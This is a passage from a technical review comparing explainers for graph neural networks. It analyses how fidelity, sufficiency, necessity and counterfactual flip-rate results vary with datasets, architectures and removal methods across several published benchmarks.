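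The size of the explanations may account for much of these very large leads. SeeExplainer has no setting for size. On Mutagenicity with a GIN, its score changed by less than a billionth between sparsity levels, while GNNExplainer's typically changed by about 0.05 and Eig-Search's by 0.13. SeeExplainer most likely returned the same subgraph at every level, although the paper presents its steady score as evidence of stability. The other methods had to cut their subgraphs to as little as a tenth of the graph.

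That would matter a lot, because this score rewards large explanations. Subtracting Fidelity- from Fidelity+ cancels the original probability and leaves $p(S) - p(G \setminus S)$, the model's output for the explanation minus its output for the rest of the graph. An explanation containing the whole graph would score $p(G)$ minus the output for an empty graph, which could easily be high. None of the paper's tables gives the size of SeeExplainer's explanations, so the results can't show that SeeExplainer beats GNNExplainer or PGExplainer at equal size.

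The paper's ablation tests have the same weakness. With a GIN on Mutagenicity, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.51 without the edges between clusters and to 0.47 without the clusters. Removing either part also makes the explanation smaller, so the drops might not show that the two parts work together.

The paper also defines the model's output as its score for the true label, not the predicted class. An explanation can therefore score well by correcting the model's mistake, even though it doesn't faithfully explain that mistake. On ENZYMES, a protein dataset, the GIN's average accuracy was only 40%, yet SeeExplainer scored 0.69. If that is a probability for the true label on test graphs, the selected fragments supported the correct answer more strongly than the model's accuracy on whole graphs would suggest.

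### A new way to perturb messages

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *NICE* that a soft mask like GNNExplainer's shrinks messages as well as hiding information. A weight of 0.5 halves a message's length in every layer, so the signals grow steadily weaker than those the network saw in training. The prediction may then change because the signals are weak rather than because an important bond is missing.

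Their method, also called NICE, replaces part of the message with noise. For a message $m$, it draws a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length and sends

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon.$$

The message is intact at $\rho = 1$ and pure noise at $\rho = 0$, and its average squared length is the same for every $\rho$. NICE learns how much of each message it must restore to recover the original prediction, then scores each edge by how much restoring its message contributes.

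The main comparison covers eight molecular tasks and measures how well the top 30% of edges match annotated bonds. NICE came first in 22 of 24 comparisons (three measures on each task). On Mutagenicity, its F1 score, which combines the share of selected bonds that are annotated with the share of annotated bonds that are selected, was 0.54, compared with 0.52 for PGExplainer, 0.32 for GNNExplainer and 0.20 for random edges. GNNExplainer came first on a task involving alkane chains, with 0.32 to NICE's 0.27.

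Agreement with annotations measures plausibility, so Luo, Yin and colleagues also plotted how well each explanation preserved the prediction when they kept between 10% and 90% of the edges. NICE had its largest lead when they kept few edges, where a good ranking matters most. But NICE is trained to preserve the prediction, so this test favours it, much as Fidelity+ favoured SubgraphX. SubgraphX is missing from this comparison too, and every model was a GIN.

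### The same baselines in different papers

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer appear in all these comparisons, so their results should give some idea of how much scores depend on the set-up. On MUTAG with a GIN, Verma and colleagues found that both methods scored 0.256 at 8 edges. In the SeeExplainer comparison, also on MUTAG with a GIN, PGExplainer scored 0.18 and GNNExplainer scored 0.01.

The models differ as well as the measures. The GIN that Yuan and colleagues trained on MUTAG classified every test molecule correctly, while the one used by Verma and colleagues was right on 80% of the whole dataset. Two networks with such different accuracy have probably learned different things about the same molecules, so an explainer that works well for one may not work well for the other.

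The ranking of explainers can also reverse when the architecture changes within a single paper. In the SeeExplainer results, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer swapped places between the GIN and the GCN on four of the ten datasets, including Mutagenicity. Verma and colleagues tested only a GIN, as did Luo, Yin and colleagues, so neither group could detect such reversals.

Baselines can also go wrong without anyone noticing. DeepLIFT, another baseline in the SeeExplainer paper, traces a prediction back through the network and learns no mask, so it has little in common with GNNExplainer. With a GIN on MUTAG, they scored 0.30 and 0.01. With a GCN, their scores were within 0.01 of each other on all ten datasets, which included molecules, proteins and film networks. The two methods may really agree on GCNs, but it is at least as likely that something in the set-up made both return nearly the same ranking.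 In that case, SeeExplainer's lead over GNNExplainer on the GCNs would be weak evidence of GNNExplainer's quality.

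## Independent benchmarks of factual explainers

Several independent groups have tried to avoid biased comparisons by running the explainers on the same trained models, but their rankings disagree. Kosan and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer as one of two preferred methods, while a benchmark of node classification ranks simple gradient methods above it. SubgraphX performed best in five of the six experiments in its own paper, but it did worse than GNNExplainer in most of a recent comparison. Much of the disagreement comes from the measures used, because an explainer can be good at finding edges that preserve a prediction but poor at finding edges whose removal changes it.

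### Seven explainers on the same GCN

Kosan and colleagues presented GNNX-BENCH at the 2024 ICLR conference. It covers the seven factual explainers they classified as perturbation-based, meaning methods that alter the graph and observe the effect on the model's output: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, TAGExplainer, GEM, SubgraphX, CF² and RCExplainer. Two earlier benchmarks together covered only three of the seven.

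Nine of the 13 datasets are used to test factual explainers. Four contain small molecules (MUTAG, Mutagenicity, AIDS and NCI1), two contain proteins (PROTEINS and DD), two are social (IMDB-B and REDDIT-B), and one contains sentences (Graph-SST2). DD has the same classification task as PROTEINS, but its graphs are much larger, with 716 edges on average. The other four datasets, ogbg-molhiv and three artificial graphs for node classification, are used mainly to test counterfactual explainers.

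Kosan and colleagues split each graph-classification dataset into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test graphs, and trained a three-layer GCN with 20 numbers in each node's vector. Its test accuracy ranged from 74% on DD to almost 100% on AIDS. The readout takes the maximum of each of the 20 numbers over all nodes, so barring ties, at most 20 nodes supply the vector the model uses to classify a graph, even in a REDDIT-B discussion with 430 users.

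The benchmark compared explanations of equal size by keeping the same number of top-ranked edges for every method. The inductive explainers were trained on the training graphs and then explained the whole dataset, including those graphs. A second run on the test graphs alone gave similar results, so this overlap probably didn't determine the ranking. SubgraphX was too slow for the full datasets, so its results come only from the test graphs, which for MUTAG means about 19 molecules.

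No explainer had the highest sufficiency on every dataset. RCExplainer did exceptionally well on MUTAG but poorly on IMDB-B and Graph-SST2. GNNExplainer's ranking also differed between REDDIT-B and the molecular datasets MUTAG and NCI1. PGExplainer did consistently worse than the other inductive methods on the test graphs. TAGExplainer's second training step made little difference.

When Kosan and colleagues averaged sufficiency over explanation sizes, GNNExplainer and RCExplainer were among the top methods on most datasets. They recommend GNNExplainer for explaining individual graphs and RCExplainer for explaining many new ones. GNNExplainer had an advantage because it fits a new mask to every graph, using a loss that rewards almost exactly what sufficiency measures. Its high rank is good evidence that the optimisation works, but not much evidence about necessity.

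Their conclusion that RCExplainer "consistently outperformed others" in efficacy and stability is too strong for sufficiency, given its results on IMDB-B and Graph-SST2. High-scoring explanations also didn't always make sense chemically. For one mutagenic molecule from MUTAG, RCExplainer's compact explanation had good statistics but no apparent chemical meaning, while CF²'s explanation overlapped most with the expected nitro group and ring. This makes RCExplainer's explanation less plausible to a chemist, but doesn't show that it was wrong about the model.

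Kosan and colleagues also ran three factual explainers on ogbg-molhiv and found that their sufficiency was about the same. All four architectures they trained on this dataset had a test accuracy between 97.2% and 97.3%. The accuracies may be this close because the models nearly always predict the more common class. If so, almost any fragment would preserve the prediction, and sufficiency would differ little between explainers.

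### Why sufficiency can fall as edges are added

In GNNX-BENCH, some sufficiency curves, including PGExplainer's on MUTAG, fell at some points as explanations grew larger. A steady rise might be expected, because a larger explanation contains more of the original graph and sufficiency must reach 1 once the explanation contains all of it.

The reason is that an edge's effect depends on which other edges are present. Suppose a model predicts "mutagenic" when the total evidence is above zero. Bonds $a$ and $b$ together contribute 1. Bond $c$ contributes −1.5 by itself, but bond $d$ cancels its effect when both are present. If an explainer ranks the bonds in the order $a, b, c, d$, the results are:

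| Bonds kept | Total evidence | Original class preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| $a, b$ | 1 | Yes |
| $a, b, c$ | −0.5 | No |
| $a, b, c, d$ | 1 | Yes |

A single list of scores can't show that $c$ is harmless only when $d$ is present. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer tune their scores on graphs in which every edge is at least partly present, so the tuning may never include $a, b, c$ without $d$. Kosan and colleagues say that the explainer learns a proxy for the effect of a set of edges, and that this proxy can be wrong about the effect of the next edge.

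Sufficiency at the smallest explanation sizes also needs careful reading, because a model assigns some class even to a graph with hardly any edges. If it assigns the same class to all such graphs, a single random edge is a "sufficient" explanation for every graph originally in that class. With two equally common predicted classes, sufficiency would then start at about 0.5 even for a random explainer. The seven methods in GNNX-BENCH don't include a random baseline, so its curves compare explainers with each other but don't show how far any of them is above chance.

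### Why necessity is low on large graphs

To measure necessity, Kosan and colleagues removed 1 to 10 edges from the graphs in six datasets. Necessity was generally low and rose as they removed more edges. It was lowest on datasets with many edges per graph, such as PROTEINS and IMDB-B, and higher on those with smaller graphs.

Differences in graph size explain part of this pattern, since ten edges are most of an AIDS molecule but only a tenth of an IMDB-B network. Kosan and colleagues use the number of edges as a proxy for sparsity, which works for comparisons within a dataset but not between datasets.

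Large graphs also tend to contain more edges that carry the same information. IMDB-B is an extreme case, since its average network has 97 edges among 20 people, about half of all possible pairs. The maximum in the readout probably adds to this effect. If a deletion lowers the highest value of one of the 20 numbers, the readout uses the second-highest value instead, which may be nearly as high in a large graph.

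Most of these explainers, including the purely factual versions of CF² and RCExplainer, don't search for necessary edges. A low necessity score may therefore reflect the explainer's objective, but it may also reflect the size of the graph or redundancy in the model, which aren't properties of the explainer.

### GNNExplainer and SubgraphX at equal size

In November 2026, Di Mauro and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer did better than SubgraphX on necessity. For each graph, they let SubgraphX choose its subgraph, gave GNNExplainer the same number of arcs, and then removed each explanation by structural deletion. The result was unexpected because SubgraphX's Shapley value takes into account what happens when the subgraph is missing, which should give it an advantage on necessity.

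They completed this test for nine dataset-model pairs. In seven, removing GNNExplainer's arcs changed the predicted class more often than removing SubgraphX's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The other two, BAMultiShapes and Synth-Dist with a GCN, showed no clear difference.

The results for Mutagenicity with a GCN show how much the conclusion depends on the measure:

| Measure on Mutagenicity, GCN | Difference in favour of GNNExplainer | 95% interval |
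|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions changed by removal | 7.24 percentage points | 5.18 to 9.54 |
| Fall in the predicted class's probability | 0.0345 | 0.0193 to 0.0511 |
| Fall in the logit | No clear difference | Includes zero |
| Sufficiency measures | No clear difference | Include zero |

A difference of 0.0345 in probability is small, but it can accompany a noticeable difference in how many predictions change if the removal leaves many molecules close to 0.50, where a slight further drop changes the class.

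The test by Di Mauro and colleagues conflicts most directly with the SubgraphX paper on MUTAG with a GCN, where the two studies reach opposite conclusions. Since they share the dataset and general architecture, the conflict may come from how each removes an explanation. SubgraphX and its original test both zero the features of absent atoms, whereas Di Mauro and colleagues deleted the arcs between the selected atoms but kept the atoms, their features and their bonds to the rest of the molecule.

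This difference could greatly affect SubgraphX's score. Suppose a model relies on the presence of a nitrogen atom, and SubgraphX correctly selects the group around it. Zeroing the group's features removes the information that the atom is nitrogen, but deleting the bonds within the group leaves that information in place. Because the models in Di Mauro and colleagues' study add up the vectors of all atoms in the readout, the nitrogen still contributes to the prediction after the bonds are deleted, and SubgraphX would get a low score even though it selected the right atoms.

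The original test also matched explanations by number of atoms, which favours SubgraphX, while the other study matched them by number of arcs, which favours GNNExplainer. A ring of six atoms has six bonds, or 12 arcs. With the same 12 arcs, GNNExplainer can select six bonds in different parts of the molecule, or one direction of 12 bonds. Deleting scattered arcs may disrupt more of the message passing than deleting one ring, even if the ring better explains how the model makes its prediction.

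A low search budget might also have hurt SubgraphX's performance, since Mahlau and colleagues found that more iterations improved its explanations. The removal method was not tailored to GNNExplainer either. The PyTorch Geometric version of GNNExplainer, which Di Mauro and colleagues used for their other checks, suppresses messages instead of deleting parts of the graph. If they used the same version here, the test relied on a kind of removal that neither explainer uses, though GNNExplainer at least works with edges.

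The mismatch in removal and the choice of arcs as the unit seem the most likely explanations. They would also fit the lack of a clear difference in sufficiency. When a test keeps 12 arcs and every atom, the atoms' features may largely determine the prediction, whichever arcs remain.

The result is good evidence that SubgraphX's lead does not carry over to edge deletion. It is much weaker evidence that GNNExplainer is more faithful, and Di Mauro and colleagues decline to rank the methods overall based on these exploratory comparisons. Scoring both methods on the same models, once by zeroing atoms and once by deleting arcs, would help show why the two studies' results differ, but neither study did this.

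### Combining sufficiency and necessity

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, rank explainers by a characterization score that rewards both necessity and sufficiency. When the measures count predicted classes, the score with equal weights is the harmonic mean of the two. An explainer with a sufficiency of 0.95 and a necessity of 0.10 scores only 0.18, while one with 0.70 and 0.60 scores 0.65. If most explainers do well on sufficiency, necessity will decide the ranking. Verma and colleagues later used a version of the score based on probabilities.

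GraphFramEx covers only node classification. Amara and colleagues compared twelve methods on ten real graphs, including citation networks, websites, Facebook pages and a network of actors. For each graph, they explained a GCN's predictions for 100 test nodes and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The main results use 10-edge explanations.

Saliency had the highest overall score. This simple method calculates how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each node's features. Gradient-based methods like this one generally did better than perturbation-based ones such as GNNExplainer and SubgraphX. Most methods found highly sufficient explanations, but only Saliency, Distance and Occlusion had a Fidelity+ above 0.6 in any of the four test settings.

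This result is compatible with GNNExplainer's strong showing in GNNX-BENCH. Kosan and colleagues ranked methods by sufficiency, which GNNExplainer optimises, while Amara and colleagues used a score that falls sharply when necessity is low. GNNExplainer would probably have ranked lower in GNNX-BENCH if the ranking had given necessity equal weight.

Distance's success suggests a weakness in the test, though, because this baseline ignores the model and ranks edges by how close they are to the classified node. Nearby edges are often necessary in node classification because all messages must pass through them, so a method can score well without using what the model has learned. On artificial graphs with planted patterns, the top method was PageRank, another baseline that ignores the model, which scores edges using random walks that keep returning to the classified node. A ranking on such graphs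 may mostly show which methods favour edges near that node.

The overall ranking averages results across four settings, which combine two types of mask with two definitions of fidelity. Masks are either soft or hard, and hard masks keep the selected edges at full strength. Fidelity to the model compares predictions before and after an edit, whereas fidelity to what Amara and colleagues call the phenomenon compares how often those predictions match the true label.

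The second definition doesn't measure faithfulness when the model is often wrong, because it counts a switch from one wrong class to another as no change. The GCN was right for only 29% of the test nodes in the actor network and 38% in Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages. For most nodes in these two graphs, the score therefore detects a change in the prediction only if the edit corrects it.

When the comparison is restricted to faithful explanations of the model, the top explainer changes to Occlusion, which had the best overall score with a hard mask. Occlusion removes one edge at a time and records the change in the prediction, and it took about 10,000 times as long as Saliency. In a separate test on five graphs, most explainers did worse on wrong predictions than on correct ones, and only Saliency could still explain the model well.

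GNNExplainer did far better on a graph linking 208,000 eBay transactions to the accounts, addresses and payment details they used. It was by far the best method there at explaining correctly identified fraud, and its explanations were both sufficient and necessary. Amara and colleagues attribute this to GNNExplainer having separate masks for edges and features, whereas Saliency derives its edge scores from the nodes.

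That explanation is plausible because the accounts and addresses have no features of their own, so a score based on node features could miss an important link between two transactions. Rex Ying, who co-authored the benchmark, also led the GNNExplainer paper, so the benchmark is less independent than the others. But its main results on the ten public graphs did not favour his method.

### Whether the architecture changes the ranking

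GNNX-BENCH's sufficiency ranking is for a GCN, so it doesn't show whether a different explainer would rank first on another architecture. Amara and colleagues tested this by comparing a GCN, a GAT and a GIN on Cora, a citation network. GNNExplainer did well on Fidelity- only with the GAT. Saliency was worse with the GCN than with the others, and Integrated Gradients was much better with the GIN. Fidelity+ results were more consistent across architectures. On this dataset, architecture therefore seemed to affect which explainers could preserve a prediction more than which ones found necessary edges. These results use the true labels as the reference, so they aren't a pure test of faithfulness to the model.

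*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2023) studied architecture on a much larger scale, testing ten explainers on eight architectures and six artificial datasets. The explainers include GNNExplainer and PGExplainer but not SubgraphX. One condition for including a method was that it shouldn't be too slow to use.

Four of the tasks involve graph classification, such as detecting a small grid or counting star-shaped patterns. Longa and colleagues explained only correct predictions and aimed for models with at least 95% training accuracy. GraphSAGE and GAT fell short of this on three of the four tasks, so the comparison is narrower than the number of architectures suggests.

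GCN was the easiest architecture to explain on average, and GIN was the hardest on every graph-classification task except counting stars. This was true for both fidelity and plausibility. Longa and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, since their GIN was about as simple as their GCN. One possible reason is that GIN sums its messages, so removing many neighbours can greatly shrink a node's vector and produce values that did not occur in training.

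A benchmark based on GIN would avoid the ambiguity about removing edges, but explainers might score worse than they would on a GCN. GNNX-BENCH uses a GCN as its standard model, so its sufficiency scores may be higher than they would be with other architectures.

The best explainer also depended on the architecture. On the grid task, the three best combinations were Integrated Gradients on edges with GraphConv, PGExplainer with a Chebyshev network, and plain edge gradients with a GCN. GraphConv and Chebyshev networks are two other message-passing designs. Across all graph-classification tasks, Integrated Gradients on edges ranked first for fidelity and plain edge gradients ranked first for plausibility.

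GNNExplainer did not top either ranking, and the best gradient-based methods did better than it. But the perturbation-based group, made up of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, did better on average than the gradient-based group. Several gradient-based methods score only nodes, and edge scores generally gave better explanations in these tasks.

Longa and colleagues measure fidelity by rescaling every explanation to weights between 0 and 1, then averaging the results over about 100 cut-off values. Small differences in this measure are hard to interpret because two explainers can keep very different numbers of nodes at the same cut-off. For example, a mask that gives every node but one a weight of 1 would keep almost the whole graph at every cut-off, which preserves the prediction, and removing those nodes would leave almost nothing. It could score very well on both parts of the measure without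 identifying anything important.

They also convert edge scores into node scores by averaging over each node's edges. If one of an atom's four bonds has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0, the atom gets 0.25. An explainer that correctly identifies a single important bond may therefore lose much of its advantage before it is tested.

The measures come from BAGEL (2022), in which Rathee and colleagues compared nine explainers on four architectures for node and graph classification. Longa and colleagues describe it as the most comprehensive earlier study, but criticise it for not investigating why some architectures are easier to explain or which explainer suits which task.

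*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced another benchmark, GraphXAI, which includes a generator of artificial graphs whose correct explanations are known. It found that existing explainers fail when the correct explanation is large. This matters for benchmarks that keep only 10 edges, since an explainer can't recover a 20-edge pattern under that limit. But the GraphXAI experiments used a single architecture, so they can't show whether the failures depend on the model.

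Two benchmarks from 2026 cover several architectures. In July, Nerini and colleagues tested eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. Many widely used methods were highly stable but scored very poorly on pertinence, a measure of relevance that doesn't require a known answer. An explainer can return the same irrelevant edges every time, so stability can't replace a test of faithfulness.

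*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses explanations from eight explainers to guide the training of GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE models, and judges the explanations by how well those models perform on out-of-distribution graphs. This tests whether an explanation is useful for learning the task. A faithful explanation of a flawed model could score badly, because the new model would learn the same flaw.

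### Molecular and social graphs

The benchmarks contain far more evidence about molecules than about social networks. Only GNNX-BENCH tests several factual explainers on both kinds of graph with the same procedure.

| Study | Molecular graphs | Social graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Kosan and colleagues | RCExplainer very strong on MUTAG; necessity higher on small graphs | RCExplainer weak on IMDB-B; necessity low on IMDB-B |
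| Di Mauro and colleagues | GNNExplainer ahead of SubgraphX in all five completed pairs | Comparison on REDDIT-B not completed |
| Amara and colleagues | None tested | Occlusion ahead of Saliency on Facebook and the actor network when explaining the model |
| Longa and colleagues | None tested | None tested |

RCExplainer's drop between MUTAG and IMDB-B is limited evidence that it is better suited to chemistry. It also did poorly on Graph-SST2, whose graphs represent sentences and have only nine edges on average, so neither the size of the graphs nor their social character can explain both results. MUTAG is also the smallest dataset, so it is a weak basis for a claim about molecules in general.

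Node features may also explain some of the differences. IMDB-B and REDDIT-B have none of their own, so researchers have to create them. Di Mauro and colleagues gave each REDDIT-B user a feature based on the number of edges at that user's node. GNNX-BENCH lists 136 features per node for IMDB-B and many more for REDDIT-B, which would fit a similar method with one feature for each possible number of edges.

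Such features can undermine a deletion test. Suppose a user has 50 replies and the model relies on that number. If the test deletes 10 of the reply edges but leaves the features alone, the features still indicate 50, so the prediction may not change even though the explainer chose the right edges. This could be another reason for the low necessity on IMDB-B, although it wouldn't apply to PROTEINS, where necessity was also low.

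The Facebook nodes in GraphFramEx are official pages with 4,714 features taken from their descriptions, and the actor nodes have 931 features based on words from their Wikipedia pages. A model can learn a lot from this text, whereas on IMDB-B it must rely on who appeared with whom. Results on these graphs are therefore a poor guide to results on IMDB-B, and vice versa, even though all three are social networks.

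## Benchmarks of counterfactual explainers

A counterfactual explainer has to find an edit to the graph that changes the predicted class. Benchmarks test this by applying the edit, rerunning the model and counting how often the prediction flips. The flip rate can be low because the explainer missed an easy edit, or high because it made large changes to the graph. Benchmarks therefore also report how many edges each edit changes, and a few check whether an edited molecule could exist.

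Kosan and colleagues compared RCExplainer, CF² and CLEAR on six graph-classification datasets, using the same GCN as in their factual tests. They set CF²'s weight $\alpha$ to 0, which leaves only its counterfactual term. The table gives flip rates, converted from their sufficiency scores, and the average number of edges changed.

| Dataset | RCExplainer | CF² | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 60%, 1.0 edges | 50%, 2.8 edges | Out of memory |
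| MUTAG | 60%, 1.1 edges | 10%, 1.0 edges | 45%, 17.2 edges |
| AIDS | 9%, 1.0 edges | 2%, 5.3 edges | 16%, 164.9 edges |
| ogbg-molhiv | 10%, 1.0 edges | 4%, 10.5 edges | Out of memory |
| PROTEINS | 4%, 1.0 edges | 0% | Out of memory |
| IMDB-B | 28%, 1.0 edges | 19%, 8.6 edges | 4%, 218.6 edges |

RCExplainer had the highest flip rate on every dataset except AIDS, and Kosan and colleagues recommend it for graph classification. But it failed to flip the prediction for about 40% of the Mutagenicity molecules, and for more than 90% of both the AIDS molecules and the proteins. The MUTAG figures come from only about 19 test molecules, and RCExplainer's flip rate on them fell from 60% to 40% and 45% with two other random seeds.

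The edit sizes are averages over only the graphs whose predictions flipped, which can make a better explainer look worse. Suppose one explainer flips the predictions for ten easy graphs by changing one edge in each. Another does the same, and also flips the predictions for 50 harder graphs by changing five edges in each. The second explainer's average edit size is 4.3, compared with 1 for the first, although it did at least as well on every graph.

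RCExplainer's result of 1.0 on PROTEINS is based on only four or five test proteins, which were probably small. Kosan and colleagues also report that its counterfactuals on this dataset kept 94% of the edges. Removing one edge from a graph with about 17 edges would leave 94% of them, whereas the average protein in the dataset has 73 edges.

CLEAR's sizes are large enough to need explaining. An average AIDS molecule has 16 atoms and therefore 120 pairs of atoms, so adding or removing a bond between every pair would take only 120 edits, fewer than CLEAR's 165. Either the count includes both directions of each bond or the molecules whose predictions flipped were larger than average. Even half of 165 would be about five times the number of bonds in an average AIDS molecule, too many edits to read as a reason for the prediction.

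The benchmark lacks a simple baseline that deletes each edge in turn and checks whether the prediction changes. This would take about 31 runs of the model for an average Mutagenicity molecule and 97 for an average IMDB-B network. It would find every counterfactual that deletes one edge, and nearly all of RCExplainer's successful edits are of this kind, so it would flip about as many graphs as RCExplainer did, or more.

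### Node classification

Kosan and colleagues tested CF-GNNExplainer only on node classification, comparing it with CF² on three artificial graphs. Each graph has small patterns attached to a larger base, and a node's class depends on whether it belongs to a pattern.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 50%, 1.0 edges | 24%, 4.6 edges |
| Tree-Grid | 91%, 1.4 edges | 1%, 7.0 edges |
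| BA-Shapes | 63%, 1.4 edges | 75%, 4.2 edges |

Kosan and colleagues conclude that CF-GNNExplainer consistently outperformed CF², although CF² had the higher flip rate on BA-Shapes. They report a spread of 0.88 for that result, which is too large for a quantity between 0 and 1 and is probably a misprint.

The overall result contradicts the CF² paper, in which Tan and colleagues reported that CF² beat CF-GNNExplainer. They had set $\alpha$ to 0.6, which gives more weight to preserving the prediction than to changing it. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 should therefore have helped CF² produce counterfactuals, but it didn't.

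Kosan and colleagues blame the size penalty in CF²'s loss. The parameter $\alpha$ only divides the weight between the factual term and the counterfactual term $L_c$, while $\lambda$ sets their weight relative to mask size. Suppose flipping the prediction requires selecting three edges and lowers $L_c$ by 0.5. With $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 0$, the flip lowers the weighted counterfactual term by 2.5 but raises the size penalty by 3. The total loss is therefore lower when the optimiser selects no edges, even though setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the factual term.

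This would account for the failures. It explains the successes less well, because a method dominated by its size penalty should not need four to seven edges where CF-GNNExplainer needs one or two. Repeating the test with a larger $\lambda$ would show whether the explanation is correct.

The later *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) supports the ranking. It found that CF-GNNExplainer flipped the predictions for more nodes than CF² on all four graphs tested. On Cora, a citation network, CF-GNNExplainer flipped every node with an average of 2.7 deletions, while CF² flipped 4%. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer flipped 39% and CF² flipped 35%.

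### The same explainer on another architecture

The flip rates above would have been very different with another GNN. Kosan and colleagues repeated the graph-classification tests on four architectures, with these flip rates for RCExplainer:

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 60% | 62% | 40% | 41% |
| MUTAG | 60% | 30% | 0% | 55% |
| AIDS | 9% | 90% | 7% | 14% |
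| ogbg-molhiv | 10% | 20% | 44% | 80% |
| PROTEINS | 4% | 12% | 70% | 54% |
| IMDB-B | 28% | 11% | 46% | 61% |

Accuracy doesn't explain the jump on AIDS, because the GAT and the GIN classified 99.7% and 98.0% of the test molecules correctly. The GAT's 90% is also hard to believe as chemistry. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis et al., 2026) reports that 1,600 of the 2,000 AIDS molecules are inactive, so most of the molecules that flipped must have gone from "inactive" to "active against HIV" after losing one bond. The result may still be an accurate finding about a fragile model.

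CF² flipped a GIN's predictions for 55% of the MUTAG molecules, while RCExplainer and CLEAR flipped none. However, CF²'s edits removed 20 edges on average. The average MUTAG molecule has 19.8 edges, so CF² must have deleted most or all of the bonds.

A flip rate depends on the model as much as on the explainer. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) tested this on Mutagenicity by replacing the classifier from each explainer's own paper with a shared one and keeping everything else the same. CF²'s flip rate fell from 82% to 62%, and that of C2Explainer, a newer method that can also add edges, fell from 98% to 69%.

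### Edits that break the molecule

A counterfactual is most useful when it describes something that could exist. Molecules nearly always consist of one connected piece, so Kosan and colleagues counted how many edited molecules remained connected. They compared this count with the number expected from the share of connected molecules in the original test set.

| Dataset | RCExplainer: expected | RCExplainer: observed | CF²: expected | CF²: observed |
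|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 233 | 70 | 207 | 0 |
| AIDS | 17.6 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| MUTAG | 11 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The shortfalls on Mutagenicity and AIDS are statistically significant, while MUTAG has too few molecules to tell.

Most of this follows from the shape of molecules. A bond outside a ring is a bridge, the only connection between the atoms on its two sides, so deleting it splits the molecule. Deleting one bond in a ring leaves the atoms connected through the rest of the ring.

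An average Mutagenicity molecule has 30.3 atoms and 30.8 bonds, and so about 1.5 independent rings. If each ring has six bonds, about 9 of the molecule's 31 bonds (29%) can be cut without splitting it. RCExplainer's edits left 70 of the expected 233 molecules connected (30%), about the same share as cutting one bond at random would.

CF² was even less likely to keep a molecule connected. A connected molecule with 30 atoms needs at least 29 bonds, so one with 31 bonds can lose at most two and stay in one piece. CF² deleted nearly three on average. A better search cannot remove this limit if the explainer can only delete bonds.

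Connectedness is also a crude standard. Kosan and colleagues showed several chemists the counterfactuals for a mutagenic molecule from MUTAG. RCExplainer changed the prediction by deleting one edge, and CF² did so by deleting three, which removed the whole nitro group. The chemists clearly preferred CF²'s edit, although it scores worse on size. It also fails the connectedness test if the nitrogen and oxygen atoms stay in the graph, disconnected from the rest of the molecule.

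The chemists' preference is evidence about plausibility. Both edits changed the model's prediction, so both accurately reflect its behavior, and the one-edge edit shows that the model's prediction changes even with most of the nitro group still in place. Kosan and colleagues don't report how many chemists they asked, and their example is a single molecule.

Methods that can add bonds can give an atom more bonds than its element allows. CLEAR broke these valence rules on both molecules that Kosan and colleagues illustrate, and CF² broke them on one. *GCFX* (2026), which introduces another generative explainer, also reports that CLEAR often produced nonsensical molecular fragments.

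### Newer methods flip more graphs with larger edits

Most explainers published since GNNX-BENCH can add edges as well as delete them, and some also change node features. Villia and colleagues compared five of the older and newer methods with a near-exhaustive search, which tries every combination of up to two deletions and two additions until the class changes. These are the results for BBBP, whose molecules have 25 bonds on average:

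| Method | Flip rate | Average edits |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exhaustive search | 65% | 1.6 |
| CF² | 22% | 2.1 |
| RSGG-CE | 34% | 4.7 |
| GIST | 38% | 28.0 |
| D4Explainer | 90% | 10.5 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 16.8 |

RSGG-CE generates graphs with a network trained to imitate the other class, and D4Explainer generates them by removing noise step by step. GIST transfers the "style" of the other class to the graph. Unlike the others, GCFExplainer aims to find counterfactuals that serve many graphs at once.

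The search had a higher flip rate and found smaller counterfactuals than CF², RSGG-CE and GIST. A molecule with 24 atoms and 25 bonds has about ten million such combinations, and some searches ran out of time, so the share of molecules with a counterfactual this small is at least 65%. CF² may have missed some counterfactuals because it can't make additions, but RSGG-CE can, so this doesn't explain its misses. Villia and colleagues conclude that no method was best overall and that the field lacks a standard benchmark.

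An explainer can also change a graph's class without finding the part that determines it. On BA-2Motifs, where one planted pattern sets the class, RSGG-CE flipped the class of 96% of the graphs, but only 32% of its edits touched the pattern.

De Sanctis and colleagues introduced XPlore, which extends CF-GNNExplainer. XPlore uses the model's gradients to decide which edges to add or delete and how to adjust the node features. They tested it on 18 datasets, and it had the highest or joint-highest flip rate on 17.

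| Dataset | CF² | CLEAR | RSGG-CE | XPlore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| AIDS | 0.1% | 17% | 20% | 32% |
| BBBP | 25% | 23% | 23% | 82% |
| PROTEINS | 16% | 0% | 59% | 65% |
| IMDB-B | 51% | 56% | 86% | 79% |
| COLLAB | 53% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

COLLAB contains researchers' collaboration networks, labelled by field of physics. Some of these rates are misleading, although they look like a large improvement for social graphs over the 28% that RCExplainer reached on IMDB-B in GNNX-BENCH.

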